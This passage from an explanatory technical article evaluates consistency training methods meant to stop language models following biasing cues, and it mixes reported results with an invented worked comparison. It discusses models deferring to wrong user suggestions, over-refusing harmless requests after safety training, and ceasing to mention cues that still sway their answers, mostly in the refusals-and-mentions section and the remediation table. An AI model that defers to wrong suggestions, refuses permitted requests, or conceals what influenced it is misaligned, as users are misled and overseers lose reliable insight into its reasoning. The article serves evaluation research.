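| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, attention matching | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, rate matching | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

Gemma's rate-matching figures for cues after the options come mostly from its preference for D. On Llama, rate matching depended much less on cue position than the other methods did. The greater strength of late cues (the original Gemma followed 88% of wrong cues at the end of the prompt and 49% at the start) doesn't explain the effect of position. When the researchers compared cues of similar strength, ACT on Llama still removed 82% of the effect for cues before the options and 17% for cues after them. New wordings made little difference by comparison.

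People often paste in a question and then add what they think, so this is a serious gap. Training with the cue at all four positions largely closed it. BCT then removed 93% of the cue's effect at the end of the prompt on Gemma and 55% on Llama. On Llama, though, the reduction at the start of the prompt fell from 72% to 38%, perhaps because each position had only a quarter of the examples. Gemma's clean accuracy was 37%, compared with 41% after ordinary BCT and 45% before training.

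Gemma also did better when the loss covered only the answer and not the question. BCT then removed 85% of the effect of cues at the end of the prompt, although every training cue still came first. That version also left out the general instruction data and used a learning rate ten times higher, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

### Refusals, mentions and general ability

Small test sets make over-refusal hard to measure. Irpan and colleagues used 191 harmless requests that looked harmful, and their 95% interval for how often Gemini answered them after BCT ran from about 67% to 84%. Measuring a 90% rate to within 3 points takes nearly 400 prompts. Their judge recorded only whether the model refused, so a vague or useless answer counted as a success. Someone should therefore read a sample of the replies, and the test should also include ordinary requests.

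The effect also varies between models. Han's group trained three models to volunteer safety warnings, such as the choking risk of giving a toddler whole cherry tomatoes, and tested them on harmless questions from similar subjects. After on-policy training, Llama's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 (1 is perfect), while the other two models scored at least as high as before.

Counting mentions only among answers that the cue changed can leave very few to examine. If 30 out of 1,000 answers switch and half of those mention the cue, the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. The original model must also mention the cue fairly often, or a drop after training will be hard to detect. Chua and colleagues checked 1,040 answers that agreed with a cue and found that, for most kinds of cue, the models never mentioned it. When the cue was a user's suggestion, the rate fell from 4% before training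 to 0% after BCT, but 4% is too low a starting point for the drop to show much.

Imran and colleagues counted any text that would make no sense without the cue, including indirect references. They acknowledge that a monitor who didn't know about the cue might miss some of these. A stricter test would give the replies to a reader who hasn't seen the prompts and ask them what influenced the answers.

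General ability needs several tests because training can damage one skill and leave others intact. After BCT training against jailbreaks, Qwen3-4B kept its science and mathematics scores but fell from 84.3% to 45.3% on IFEval, which checks whether replies obey precise instructions, such as a word limit.

### After further training

Developers often fine-tune a model again after safety training. To test whether BCT's effect would last, Gupta's group trained each model for 125 more steps on harmless instructions and answers. The extra training made Llama follow wrong cues more often, with or without BCT. The rate rose from 35.0% to 49.2% for the BCT-trained model and from 55.5% to 69.9% for the original. BCT's advantage stayed at about 20 points, so the extra training had not specifically undone BCT.

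The same was broadly true of the other methods, although the estimates are imprecise and ACT on Llama may have lost some of its advantage. Users will still encounter the higher rate, whatever its cause, so it makes sense to do consistency training late and to repeat the cue tests on the final model.

### A worked comparison with invented results

The figures in this example are invented. A developer trains one model in two ways, producing model P with BCT and model Q with rewards for correct answers, using cues that are sometimes right. Each has its own control. The test has 1,000 questions, and to keep the arithmetic simple, every version answers the same 700 correctly without a cue. A right cue never makes a correct answer wrong, and a wrong cue never corrects a wrong answer.

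| Invented results | Original | P | P's control | Q | Q's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers spoiled by a wrong cue (of 700) | 280 | 35 | 105 | 105 | 252 |
| Wrong answers fixed by a right cue (of 300) | 180 | 30 | 105 | 150 | 174 |
| Correct when every cue is wrong (of 1,000) | 420 | 665 | 595 | 595 | 448 |
| Correct when every cue is right (of 1,000) | 880 | 730 | 805 | 850 | 874 |
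| Correct when 60% of cues are right (of 1,000) | 696 | 704 | 721 | 748 | 704 |

P does clearly better than Q when the cues are wrong, because it follows only 5% of them (35 of 700) and Q follows 15%. With correct cues, Q scores higher, 850 to 730. If users are right 60% of the time, P's expected score is $0.4 \times 665 + 0.6 \times 730 = 704$, and Q's is $0.4 \times 595 + 0.6 \times 850 = 748$. P is barely better than the original model.

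P looks even worse when compared with its control. Wrong-cue following fell by 35 points in P, from 40% to 5%, but it also fell by 25 points in the control. The cued prompts added the other 10 points of resistance but removed a lot of useful help, so the control beats P by 17 questions. That gap is only slightly larger than sampling error, so the developer should repeat the training before relying on it. Q beats its own control by 44 questions, which is far outside sampling error.

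The decision depends on how reliable users are. P gets 70 more questions right than Q when cues are wrong, and 120 fewer when they are right. If $r$ is the share of cues that are right, Q is better when

$$120\,r > 70\,(1-r)$$

or when $r$ is above about 0.37. With users who are right 60% of the time, the developer should choose Q and continue with the remaining tests. For a quiz on popular misconceptions, where users might be right only 20% of the time, P would be the better choice.

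### What each bad result calls for

| Result | What to change first |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy falls, and the control's falls too | The filter, if many targets are wrong; otherwise use a lower learning rate or fewer steps |
| The model still follows wrong cues of the trained type | The method's settings and the number of examples, then the method itself |
| Correct cues lose as much influence as wrong ones | The removed text, by keeping any evidence in the clean prompt; for bare guesses, the method, by rewarding right answers |
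| New cue types or positions still work | The removed text, by training on more kinds of cue in more places |
| The model refuses harmless requests | The filter, by adding harmless lookalikes with helpful answers |
| The model stops mentioning cues that still sway it | The thing matched, by matching how often an answer appears and not the whole reply |
| General ability falls | The data mix, by adding the model's own answers to ordinary requests; then the method, by scoring the student's own replies |
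| The control does as well as the trained model | The method, since the cued prompts are adding nothing |

After any of these changes, the developer needs to run the whole plan again, because fixing one failure can cause another. For example, training at more positions lowered Gemma's clean accuracy. The final test also needs questions that weren't used to choose the settings. Following Irpan's approach, Gupta's group chose learning rates using a score that combined clean accuracy with resistance to wrong cues. This score never rewards a model for accepting a correct suggestion. Adding accuracy under correct cues, weighted by how often real users are right, would keep the developer from selecting the model that ignores users most.
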